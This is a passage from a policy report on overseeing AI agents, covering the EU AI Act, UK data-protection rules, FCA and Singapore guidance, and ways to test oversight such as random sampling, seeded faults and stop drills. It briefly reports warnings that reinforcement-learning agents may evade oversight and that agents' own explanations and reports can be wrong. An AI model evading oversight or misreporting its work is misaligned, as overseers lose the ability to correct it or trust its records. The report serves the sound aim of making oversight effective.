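The EU's AI Act goes furthest in describing what an overseer needs. Its oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness or deciding who gets essential public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

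- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system in operation. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

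Suppose a council in an EU country buys the agent that stops housing support when a tenant's income passes a threshold. The supplier would have to give officials a way to understand what the agent did and to restore a tenant's support. The council would have to choose an official who knows the benefit rules and has the authority to overrule the agent. This division of duties is a strength of the Act because an overseer can't check a payslip that the screen doesn't show, and often only the supplier can change the screen.

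The Act's logging rules reveal less about how well people oversee a system. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it runs. The log has to identify the people who verified the results only if the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The council's log could therefore comply without showing whether any official had looked at a tenant's file. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so if a tenant lost her support in January and found a lawyer in August, the log might already be gone.

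Probably none of these duties would apply to the savings agent, even in an EU country. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act does not define an agent. In their analysis, the rules that apply depend on an agent's field, its actions and whose rights it affects. They class a finance agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. A tool that suggests credit scores to a loan officer can therefore be high-risk even though she decides every case, while an agent that can move up to £50 million a month without approval may not be.

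The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and public benefits, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. No council or bank has yet had to defend its oversight under Article 14.

### Does Article 14 allow review after the fact?

Many firms worry that Article 14 requires a "human in the loop", though it doesn't use that phrase. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, complained that the AI Act and data-protection law leave expectations for agents unclear, and that such requirements can seem fundamentally at odds with agents, which are meant to act without constant human involvement. Its members have an interest in a flexible reading, but Article 14's wording partly supports that reading.

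Article 14 requires oversight while a system is in use, but not necessarily before every action. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must also be able to "reverse" an output, which they can do only after the system has produced one. The legislators required human approval case by case for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work.

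But the same article makes it hard to rely on later review alone, because oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation and stop it. If an official first reads about a tenant's case four weeks after her support stopped, he can restore the payments, but she may already have missed her rent, and the agent will have made another four weeks of decisions before he can stop it.

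Article 14 therefore probably allows an agent to act without approval, but probably not if people learn of its actions too late to prevent serious harm. The council would have a better case if it delayed each termination by two weeks, set an alarm for unusual numbers of terminations and gave an official the power to stop the agent at once. A court could still read the article more strictly or more loosely.

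Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for Article 14 must address the gap in oversight that opens when a system takes many steps on its own. They also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, may evade oversight. This would be a particular problem for later review, which depends on records of what the agent did. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

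A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn the EU AI Act's rules on logging, transparency and oversight into technical requirements. The standard is voluntary, but once the EU formally adopts such a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and the standards bodies hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, had issued no guidance on agents.

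Even a good standard may not fix a weakness in Article 14, which mostly lists what overseers must be able to do and sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could inspect, test and correct the agent's code, yet they failed to fix 61% of the silent faults. A supplier could show that its system has a clear screen and a working stop button without knowing how often overseers notice a wrong decision.

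### Did a person take part in the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

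Courts have considered how much influence people had on a decision, not just whether they were formally involved. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily, even though they made the final choice. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts.

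In the UK's version of the law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most significant automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. According to a guide by the technology vendor GLACIS (2026), the new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

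Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. In earlier guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, expected a reviewer to weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it.

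Suppose an official at a UK council approves 300 terminations of housing support in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, which gives her 90 seconds for each. If she only confirms that the payslip exceeds the threshold, her part looks symbolic even though her name is on every decision. If she can ask tenants for more information and sometimes rejects the agent's recommendation, her involvement may be meaningful, although 90 seconds leaves little time for either.

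An official who only checks monthly totals, or reads a sample of cases after support has stopped, would probably fail the test, because it concerns involvement in taking the decision and the agent has already taken it by then. The people who chose the income threshold were setting a rule for all tenants, and nobody considered this tenant's payslip. The council could still argue that those people took the decision when they chose the threshold. The government can make regulations clarifying what counts as meaningful involvement, so this reading could change.

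In the UK, failing the test doesn't by itself make the decision unlawful, but it triggers the safeguards in Article 22C. The council must give the tenant information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

These safeguards could help her more than an official's approval would have, because she can explain that her payslip included a one-off payment of back pay, which her file doesn't show.

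But the safeguards depend on people using them. Suppose the agent ends support in 2,000 cases a month and is wrong in 40 of them. If a quarter of the tenants wrongly cut off contest the decision and officials correct every mistake they hear about, 10 tenants get their support back and 30 don't. Article 22C doesn't require the council to keep paying while a tenant contests the decision, although other laws might. UK law now also gives people a right to complain directly to an organisation about its use of their data, from 19 June 2026 according to GLACIS, but the tenant still has to make the complaint.

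The law also gives the council an incentive to add a token human review, because the safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply if it can show that an official was meaningfully involved. A tenant could lose her right to human intervention because an official had spent 90 seconds on her file, so the test for meaningful involvement has to be strict enough to exclude token reviews.

Most of the savings agent's transfers probably fall outside these rules, since moving £1,500 between two protected accounts rarely has an effect as serious as a legal one. A transfer that caused a customer to lose her flat might be covered, but the bank couldn't have identified it in advance without knowing her plans. The bank could avoid sorting transfers by giving every customer an easy way to have a person review one.

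### What the FCA expects from results

The FCA's rules cover the savings agent, and they put more weight on what happens to customers than on how the bank arranges its checks. The Consumer Duty, for example, requires good outcomes whether or not anyone approves the transfers. The FCA's October publication on good practice applies this approach to AI. *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the publication has 20 short case studies and covers AI that a firm builds, buys, uses as part of another system or gives to staff to support their decisions.

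The FCA does not treat a human reviewer as proof of control. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), another law firm's summary, the FCA warns that firms can rely too heavily on manual review, which gives them false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain. Review can also turn into box-ticking. According to Mondaq, a firm that depends on a person to prevent poor outcomes should consider whether to change the model or its use. For the savings agent, this would mean making it look up withdrawal charges instead of relying on an overseer to spot them.

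The features the FCA associates with safe use include clearly defined oversight and escalation triggers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their agents. A bank can't test or stop an agent it has lost track of, and Knight Capital's staff didn't know that one of their servers still held old code. A useful entry for the savings agent would list its limits, its current model, the date of its last test and the employee who can stop it.

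The publication partly answers how much a senior manager must understand. Lewis Silkin report that managers don't have to become technical specialists but must understand the risks well enough to oversee them. National Law Review describes documentation gaps at firms with no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. If the head of savings asked about withdrawal charges before launch, she should be able to show when she asked and what her staff replied.

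The FCA's November expectations for agents are closer to a list of things firms should demonstrate. According to The Paypers, a firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and which controls it needs to manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". A weekly review can't provide control in real time, so the bank would also need to show its payment limits, alarms and power to stop the agent.

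An advantage of this approach is that the bank can't excuse a bad result by pointing to a completed checklist. Another is that the bank can choose the most effective check. National Law Review describes a firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it. The savings bank could test its weekly summary the same way, by asking customers whether they had gained or lost money on a transfer.

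But averages can make bad outcomes hard to see. Suppose that 39,600 of the agent's 40,000 monthly transfers each earn a customer £45 over a year, while the other 400 each earn £2 but cost the customer £60. The average gain per transfer is still about £44. A report of that average would look excellent, although 400 transfers left customers worse off. The bank has to look for those transfers separately, which requires data on charges that it may not have.

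Firms also can't know in advance exactly how much evidence will be enough. The FCA's examples are only illustrative, so a bank may learn what the regulator considers adequate only after something has gone wrong. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October that his priority was making full use of existing powers. The regulator also plans a framework for agentic finance that will cover identity, delegated authority, execution and accountability, but according to Mondaq there is no further detail on how it would work.

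### Singapore's advice to audit the overseers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary guidance for organisations in any industry, while the SAFR proposal for checking agents' actions covers only finance. IMDA updated the framework to version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. In it, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale.

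IMDA's framework adapts Feng and colleagues' levels of human involvement. At the observer level, people may audit the agent's actions afterwards. The framework recommends choosing approval checkpoints based on what is at stake and whether the action can be undone.

The framework recommends checking whether oversight still works after people have been doing it for a while, which the AI Act's list of abilities does not cover. IMDA advises regular audits and suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. It also wants employees to keep the skills their work depends on. At the bank, those skills would include comparing two savings accounts without asking the agent.

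Suppose the savings agent escalates 400 transfers a month to the overseer. In January, she rejects 20 of them (5%), and in June she rejects 4 (1%). The agent may have improved, or she may have stopped reading. If her typical response time has fallen from two minutes to four seconds, it's more likely that she stopped reading. But a long response time doesn't prove she was careful, because the request may have waited while she was at lunch. The bank can use these measures to decide where to investigate, but not to work out how many bad transfers she missed.

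Because the guidance is voluntary, IMDA can revise it quickly as companies learn what works, and a small firm can adopt the parts it needs. But a careless firm can ignore it, and any firm can claim to follow it without a regulator checking. The companies that supply feedback and case studies have practical experience, though they have little reason to report failures in their own oversight.

Researchers have reached a similar view of what agents need, but give less detail about what a regulator should demand. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), grew out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and the last is human oversight. Auditability, interruptibility and legibility are separate principles, but an overseer needs all three because she must be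 able to examine records, stop the agent and understand its actions.

Bengio and colleagues describe the consensus as scientific rather than as a policy document, and acknowledge that the evidence is more mature for some principles than for others. They also point out that AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The other approaches barely address this problem. If the bank used a second model to choose which transfers its overseer saw, it would have to test both that model and the overseer.

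### Which approach would find the mistake?

The £60 charge and the tenant's loss of support require different evidence. The charge is too small for most customers to contest, so a right to human intervention would help only those who complained. An outcomes approach suits it well because the bank can search all 40,000 transfers for losses and refund customers who never noticed them.

In the tenant's case, by contrast, the council could analyse thousands of decisions and find nothing odd about hers, because the payslip was genuine and the calculation was correct. A right to explain her circumstances is much more likely to expose the mistake. The council could make that more likely still by asking her about unusual income before it stopped the payments, and this wouldn't require an official to approve every case.

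Neither approach would be fast enough for a fault that made the agent stop support for every tenant on the same night. The council would need the abilities listed in Article 14, especially to stop the agent and reverse what it had done. It could test these before launch by staging such a fault with fictional tenants and timing how long the official on duty took to notice it, stop the agent and restore the payments.

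## What each kind of evidence can prove

Mills expects firms to struggle to prove meaningful human control once people only observe an AI agent. A bank can still gather plenty of evidence about its savings agent, but each piece supports a narrow claim. A log can prove that the agent kept to its limits, and a drill can prove that staff can stop it, but neither shows that the transfers were good for customers.

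### Reasons, tests and logs

The earliest evidence is the bank's reasons for its limits. Suppose it chose £2,000 because 95% of the transfers customers made themselves last year were smaller. A regulator can check that, and the bank can revisit the figure if customers' habits change. If the bank says only that £2,000 is normal in the industry, the regulator has little to check. A dated record of the reasons shows that somebody thought about the risk before launch, but it doesn't show that the limits work. The bank had sensible reasons for both its caps, and they still allowed a £60 charge for £2 of interest.

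Before launch, staff can choose which cases to test. Fifty old accounts with withdrawal charges would reveal more about how the agent treats charges than thousands of ordinary transfers. But staff can test only the situations they think of, and the results go out of date when a supplier changes the model. IMDA therefore advises organisations to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new review.

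Logs cover every transfer, so software can confirm that none of the 40,000 exceeded £2,000. Logs are more useful if they include attempts that the payment system blocked. If the agent tried to send £2,300 forty times in one night, customers would lose nothing, but the bank would learn that only the payment system was keeping the agent within its limit. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, whose log includes blocked actions and is designed to be tamper-proof. This protects entries from later changes but doesn't ensure that they were accurate when recorded.

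The agent's own explanations are the weakest part of a log. Passi and Singh warn that these are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and call them a poor substitute for reliable records.

### Why a low intervention rate proves little

Intervention records show how often an overseer rejects, stops or reverses a transfer. The number of bad transfers she stops depends on three things:

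bad transfers stopped = transfers she sees × share that are bad × share of the bad ones she notices

In the month when the overseer rejected four of the 400 transfers that the agent escalated, there may have been only four bad transfers, all of which she noticed, or there may have been 40, of which she noticed one in ten. The bank's intervention records would be identical in both cases, although it has a good agent and a good overseer in the first and neither in the second.

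A high rejection rate is ambiguous too, because she may be rejecting good transfers. IMDA suggests looking for overseers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Suppose the bank assigns escalations at random, and over six months four overseers each reject about 24 of 480 while a fifth rejects only 5. The difference probably comes from the overseers rather than the agent. But the bank still doesn't know who is right, and all five overseers may be missing the same faults.

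The number of clicks or messages is weak evidence that a person was thinking about what the AI did. Before their experiment with planted faults, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted mainly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

Written reasons are better evidence. The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. If the overseer writes that she rejected a transfer because it cost £60 and earned £2, others can check whether she was right. But the log of overrides can't include the bad transfers she approved. To estimate how many there were, the bank needs evidence that doesn't depend on what she noticed.

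### What 300 clean transfers prove

One way to get evidence is to have a second person check a random sample of the agent's transfers. Suppose she examines 300 of the month's 40,000 and finds nothing wrong. The agent may still have made mistakes that the sample missed, so the useful question is how high the fault rate could be.

If a share *p* of all transfers is faulty, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no faulty transfers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so if the bank finds no faults in the sample, it can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

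A fault rate of 1% would mean 400 bad transfers a month, which at £60 each would cost customers £24,000. Larger samples give a stronger result but take longer to check.

| Clean transfers in the sample | Fault rate is below about | Bad transfers this still allows each month | Time to check, at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 400 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 | 167 hours |
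| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 500 hours |

If 0.1% of transfers were bad, a sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of containing at least one bad transfer. At that rate, an agent that made 40 bad transfers every month would have a 41% chance of passing three monthly checks in a row.

The strength of the result depends on how many transfers are checked and hardly at all on their share of the total, so requiring every bank to check 1% of its transfers would be a poor rule. A bank with 40,000 transfers would check 400, but a bank with 4,000 would check 40, and finding no faults in those 40 would only show that its fault rate was below about 7%.

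The bank can add months together. Ten clean months of 300 transfers each are as good as one clean sample of 3,000, provided the agent and the accounts it uses have stayed much the same. If the supplier replaces the model in the sixth month, the count has to start again.

The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and the errors they will tolerate. A bank should do this before it looks at the results, because otherwise it can call whatever it found acceptable.

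### Testing the reviewers

In the sums so far, we have assumed that the reviewer recognises every bad transfer she sees. A bank can test this assumption with seeded faults, which are errors it plants on purpose. It would mix records of fictional bad transfers into her queue, so no customer's money would move.

Suppose the bank plants 50 bad transfers and its reviewers catch 40. The best estimate of their detection rate is 80%, but with only 50 planted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At 80%, checking 300 transfers gives about as much evidence as checking 240 perfectly. The bound on the fault rate then rises from 1% to 1.25%, or up to 500 bad transfers a month. If reviewers catch only 67%, it rises to about 1.5%, or up to 600 a month.

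An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose reviewers caught all 25 seeded transfers with withdrawal charges but only 15 of the 25 with unsuitable notice periods. Their overall score would still be 40 out of 50, but they would have missed two in five of the transfers that might lead to somebody losing a flat.

If the bank added all 50 planted faults to one batch of 300 transfers, one in seven would be bad, and reviewers would probably become more alert than usual. Adding five a month would be more realistic but would take ten months. The faults also need to be as hard to spot as real ones, so somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the score should choose them. The bank should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50.

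The bank should tell reviewers that it plants faults, but not where. It should also show them the faults they missed, since feedback seemed to help the programmers that Dissanayake and colleagues tested.

Regulators have so far shown little interest in such tests. The ICO's closest suggestion is "mystery shopping exercises", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information, and it lists these only as an option to consider. They seem to test whether the reviewer sticks to a correct judgement, not whether she notices a fault.

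### Looking where the worst harm would be

Random samples are likely to miss rare harms, even serious ones. Suppose four of the 40,000 monthly transfers leave a customer unable to pay the deposit on a flat. A random sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the bank would have to check about 21,000 transfers.

The bank would do better to check the kinds of transfer that are likely to cause such harm. Perhaps 600 transfers a month put more than half of a customer's savings into an account with a notice period, and these include three of the four harmful transfers. If the bank checked 300 of the 600 at random, it would have about an 88% chance of including at least one harmful transfer. The reviewer would also have to ask each customer whether the transfer had caused a problem.

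The bank still needs the random sample because the fourth harmful transfer is among the other 39,400, and so are any kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. The bank also can't use the targeted sample to estimate the overall fault rate, because it chose those transfers for their risk.

### Stop drills

In a stop drill, the bank stages a fault without warning and times how long staff take to halt the agent. Suppose it runs one at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The alarm sounds after ten minutes, the employee on duty reads it 25 minutes later, and the agent stops five minutes after that. At its usual pace, the agent would make about 37 transfers in those 40 minutes, which could cost customers about £2,200 in charges. The bank also learns that most of the delay came from waiting for someone to read the alarm, so a second person on call would help more than a faster alarm.

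The drill should stop the real agent, because a stop button that works on a test copy may not be connected to the live system. Pausing the agent for ten minutes would delay about nine transfers and barely affect customers. Staff can then check what happened to transfers already under way and whether the agent stayed off until someone restarted it.

Another drill would test what happens when the agent escalates a transfer and nobody answers. IMDA advises systems to deny an action by default if its approvers can't be reached, so the transfer should not go through. The ICO suggests having a fallback, such as manual processing, in case an AI system fails. A fallback also matters for stopping an agent, because staff may hesitate to switch it off if the bank has no other way to do its work.

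Langer and colleagues count the time people take to resolve a problem as one measure of effective intervention. A drill at the bank measures this time, but only for one employee on one night. The staged fault is also easy to recognise, and staff who stop it in 40 minutes may take months to notice a subtler one.

### Outcomes and complaints

Customer outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether the agent does its job. For every transfer, the bank can compare the extra interest with any charges. It also needs to know what would have happened without the agent, because customers may have earned more anyway if rates rose everywhere. To estimate this, the bank could compare them with similar customers who are still waiting to join.

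The figures should come from a source other than the agent. Mills thinks AI may become the main way leading firms produce evidence of outcomes. But if the model that misread an account's terms also writes the bank's report, it may repeat the mistake and report that nobody paid a charge, even though the old bank's statement would show the £60 charge.

Complaints can reveal harms that no log records, such as a missed house purchase, but most people who lose a small sum probably won't complain. Suppose 400 of a bank's 40,000 transfers go wrong, each costing a different customer a £60 charge, and 20 of those customers complain. If the bank relied on complaints, it would estimate that one transfer in 2,000 had gone wrong, when the true figure was one in 100.

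If the bank then searches its records and finds all 400 affected customers, it learns that only one in 20 complained. It can use this rate as a rough guide to harms that its records don't show, though people are more likely to complain about losing a flat than about losing £60. A month without complaints might only mean that customers couldn't find the form.

### What a regulator can reasonably ask for

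A request for evidence is reasonable if it passes four tests. The evidence must be able to reveal a failure, the firm must be able to obtain it, its cost must be proportionate to the possible harm, and collecting it must respect people's privacy. The examples below apply these tests to some possible requests.

| What the regulator asks for | Is it reasonable? |
| --- | --- |
| Certificates showing that overseers have completed their training | Not as proof of oversight, since an overseer who misses every fault can have one too |
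| Proof that the agent will never misread an account's terms | No, because no firm can obtain it |
| A ten-minute check of all 40,000 transfers | No, because it would take about 6,700 hours a month, and software can find the charges far more cheaply |
| Customers' messages and calendars, to show when they needed their money | No, because the bank can simply ask them |
| A random sample of 300 transfers, with the reviewers' results on seeded faults | Yes, if reviewers see only the details they need |

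Overseers' privacy matters as well as customers'. Scoring a bank's overseers on deliberately planted faults would show more about whether they notice mistakes than recording their screens all day, and would be less intrusive.

The third test is whether the cost fits the harm. If reviewers cost £30 an hour, checking 300 transfers costs £1,500 a month and checking 3,000 costs £15,000. The larger sample lowers the losses that could go unnoticed from £24,000 a month to £2,400. That may be worth an extra £13,500 once, after the launch or a change of model. It would be hard to justify every month, because the smaller samples add up over time and software can search every transfer for charges.

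### How much does oversight cost?

A widely repeated figure suggests that oversight is the main expense of running an agent. *Why most enterprise AI agent programs overspend and what actually fixes it*, from the software vendor meshIQ, says that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of variable running costs "in real deployments". *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from an executive at the database company MongoDB, says McKinsey "found" the same range for a customer-service agent in banking.

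The consulting firm McKinsey estimates in its article *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) that when an agent performs a customer-service task in banking, the charge for using the AI model is often 20% to 25% of the variable cost, while human oversight makes up 70% to 75%. The article gives no sample or method for these figures, which also leave out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

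Even if the estimate is right, oversight can be a large share of the total cost without being expensive. Suppose oversight costs 30p per task and the model costs 10p, so oversight is 75% of the total. If the model's price halves, oversight's share rises to 86%, although the bank spends no more on it. In McKinsey's own example of opening a bank account, the total cost falls from about $50–150 per customer to $10–30, with two to four teams of people providing oversight.

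McKinsey recommends redesigning work so that fewer cases need a person. A bank can do this by fixing the agent so that it makes fewer doubtful transfers, or by raising the threshold for review so that people see fewer of them. Both would save money, but the second would leave customers with more of the losses. The MongoDB executive argues in the letter in The Business Times that a checkpoint may be necessary even if people rarely intervene, and that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls. Seeded faults would show whether it controls that risk.

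### What only the model provider can supply

A bank that buys its model from a provider can't produce all of this evidence itself. Only the provider knows exactly which version ran on a given night, what changed in the latest update, how the new version did in internal tests, and which faults other customers have reported.

The bank can partly make up for missing information by running the agent on the same 200 test accounts every night. If the agent suddenly chooses different accounts, something has probably changed. But a new fault that affects one transfer in a thousand has only an 18% chance of appearing in such a test.

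IMDA advises organisations to require disclosures from outside suppliers and to ask for security and control features, such as logs of the tools an agent used. If a supplier won't provide them, the organisation should consider another supplier or give the agent less to do. For example, the bank could lower the limit on each transfer to £200, though more small transfers might mean more charges. Passi and Singh recommend that firms using agents also have audit rights, with access to incident records and an independent review.

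A small bank may not be able to get such terms from a large AI company. Regulators have more power in some cases. Mills explains that the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority then oversee the services it provides to the sector. But this regime addresses failures that could disrupt many firms, so it may not help a bank find out why one model misread a withdrawal charge.

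### An evidence file for the savings agent

The bank could keep its evidence in one file and decide in advance which results would make it act. The thresholds below are examples.

| Evidence | What the file contains | What would make the bank act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons for the limits | Each limit, the reason for it, who approved it and when | Nobody can justify a limit, or the reason no longer applies |
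| Tests before launch | Results for the current version on 500 old accounts, including 50 with charges | The agent chooses a transfer that costs more than it earns, or the version changes |
| Log | A check of every transfer against the limits, and a list of blocked attempts | One transfer exceeds a limit, or blocked attempts rise sharply |
| Customer outcomes | Interest and charges for every transfer, taken from account statements | A customer has lost money and the bank hasn't refunded it |
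| Random sample | 300 transfers a month | Reviewers find a bad transfer |
| Targeted sample | 100 high-risk transfers a month, with a question to each customer | A customer reports serious harm |
| Seeded faults | Five a month, with results for each type of fault | Reviewers catch fewer than 40 of the last 50, or repeatedly miss one type |
| Interventions | Each overseer's rejections and reasons | The rate changes and no other evidence explains why |
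| Stop drills | Two unannounced drills a year, at least one at night | Staff take more than an hour to stop the agent |
| Complaints | Causes, response times, and the share of affected customers who complained | A complaint reveals a fault that every other check missed |
| Provider's statement | The current model version, recent changes and known faults | The provider changes the model without notice |

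The two samples would take about 67 hours a month. If everything else took another 13 hours, the whole file would take about 80 hours a month, or half of one person's working time. At £30 an hour, that would cost £2,400 a month, or 24p per customer.

Based on the file, the bank could say that the agent kept to its limits, that the rate of bad transfers was probably below a stated figure, that reviewers noticed most of the faults the bank had planted, and that staff could stop the agent within a measured time. It could say that someone had judged a particular transfer only if that transfer was in a sample or had reached an overseer.

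### A stricter file for refused insurance claims

An agent that refuses insurance claims needs stronger evidence because a wrong refusal can do far more damage, such as leaving a family with a leaking roof for months. Suppose an insurer's agent refuses 50 of its 500 claims a day, including the ten wrong refusals in the earlier example. The insurer should keep the same kinds of evidence as the bank, with these changes.

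| Part of the file | Stricter version |
| --- | --- |
| Approval | A person decides every refusal before the customer hears about it |
| Random sample | Each month, a second reviewer decides 300 of the refused claims without seeing the earlier answers |
| Seeded faults | Valid claims that look as though the policy excludes them |
| Accepted refusals | The insurer reopens 100 refusals a month that customers did not challenge |
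| Outcomes | Refusal rates and successful appeals for different groups of customers |
| Letters | Reviewers check that each sampled letter gives the real reason and explains how to appeal |
| Stop drills | Staff halt refusals while valid claims continue to be paid by hand |

Deciding 50 refusals a day at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours, the work of two or three people. The insurer could afford this, so it would need a good reason to let the agent refuse claims alone.

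Approval alone doesn't prove that staff reviewed a decision properly, because they may read large payouts carefully and only glance at refusals. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a similar case in recruitment. A manager could see every candidate's answers but looked mainly at candidates the software had rated green, and barely glanced at the red-rated ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

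The second reviewer should therefore focus on refusals. Among 20 refusals by the agent, she would find about four wrong ones, far more than among 20 of its decisions chosen at random. If she checked 300 of the month's 1,500 final refusals and agreed with all of them, the insurer could say that fewer than about 15 of the 1,500 were wrong, assuming her judgement was perfect.

That assumption is less safe for claims than for savings, because two careful people can read the same policy differently. The insurer should measure how often its reviewers disagree. If they disagree on 5% of claims, a 6% rate of disagreement with the agent is weak evidence about the agent's quality. Seeded claims need clear answers for the same reason.

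Comparing groups of customers could reveal whether the agent wrongly refuses disabled people more often than others. But it requires sensitive data, so the insurer could have a separate team do the comparison and show managers only the totals.

### Paperwork and late results

Files like these could become a formality. A bank could fill in all 11 rows the way Knight Capital assessed its trading controls, by confirming that its existing controls worked without asking which controls were missing. Targets can make this worse. If managers expect overseers to reject 5% of escalated transfers, an overseer who finds nothing wrong may reject good transfers to reach the target.

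The best protection is for the regulator to repeat some of the tests. It could pick 30 transfers from the log and ask the bank to explain them, or supply 20 seeded faults of its own. If reviewers catch 80% of faults according to the file but only five of the regulator's 20, the regulator has good reason to doubt the file. The bank should also drop any item whose result couldn't change a decision. The fixed amount of work that remains still weighs more heavily on small firms, and some may reasonably decide that an agent isn't worth it.

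Outcome data show a loss only after a customer has suffered it, but the bank can reduce the number of people affected by starting small. With 100 customers, the agent would make about 1,200 transfers in three months. If 1% were harmful, there would be 12 harmful transfers before the bank saw the results, compared with 1,200 if it had launched the agent for all 10,000 customers.

A small launch doesn't help when the harm takes years to appear, as it might with a pension. The bank would then have to rely on tests, seeded faults and expert review, and keep good enough records to find and compensate anyone harmed. If no early evidence could reveal the harm, and nobody could repair it later, a regulator could reasonably require a person to approve each such decision.
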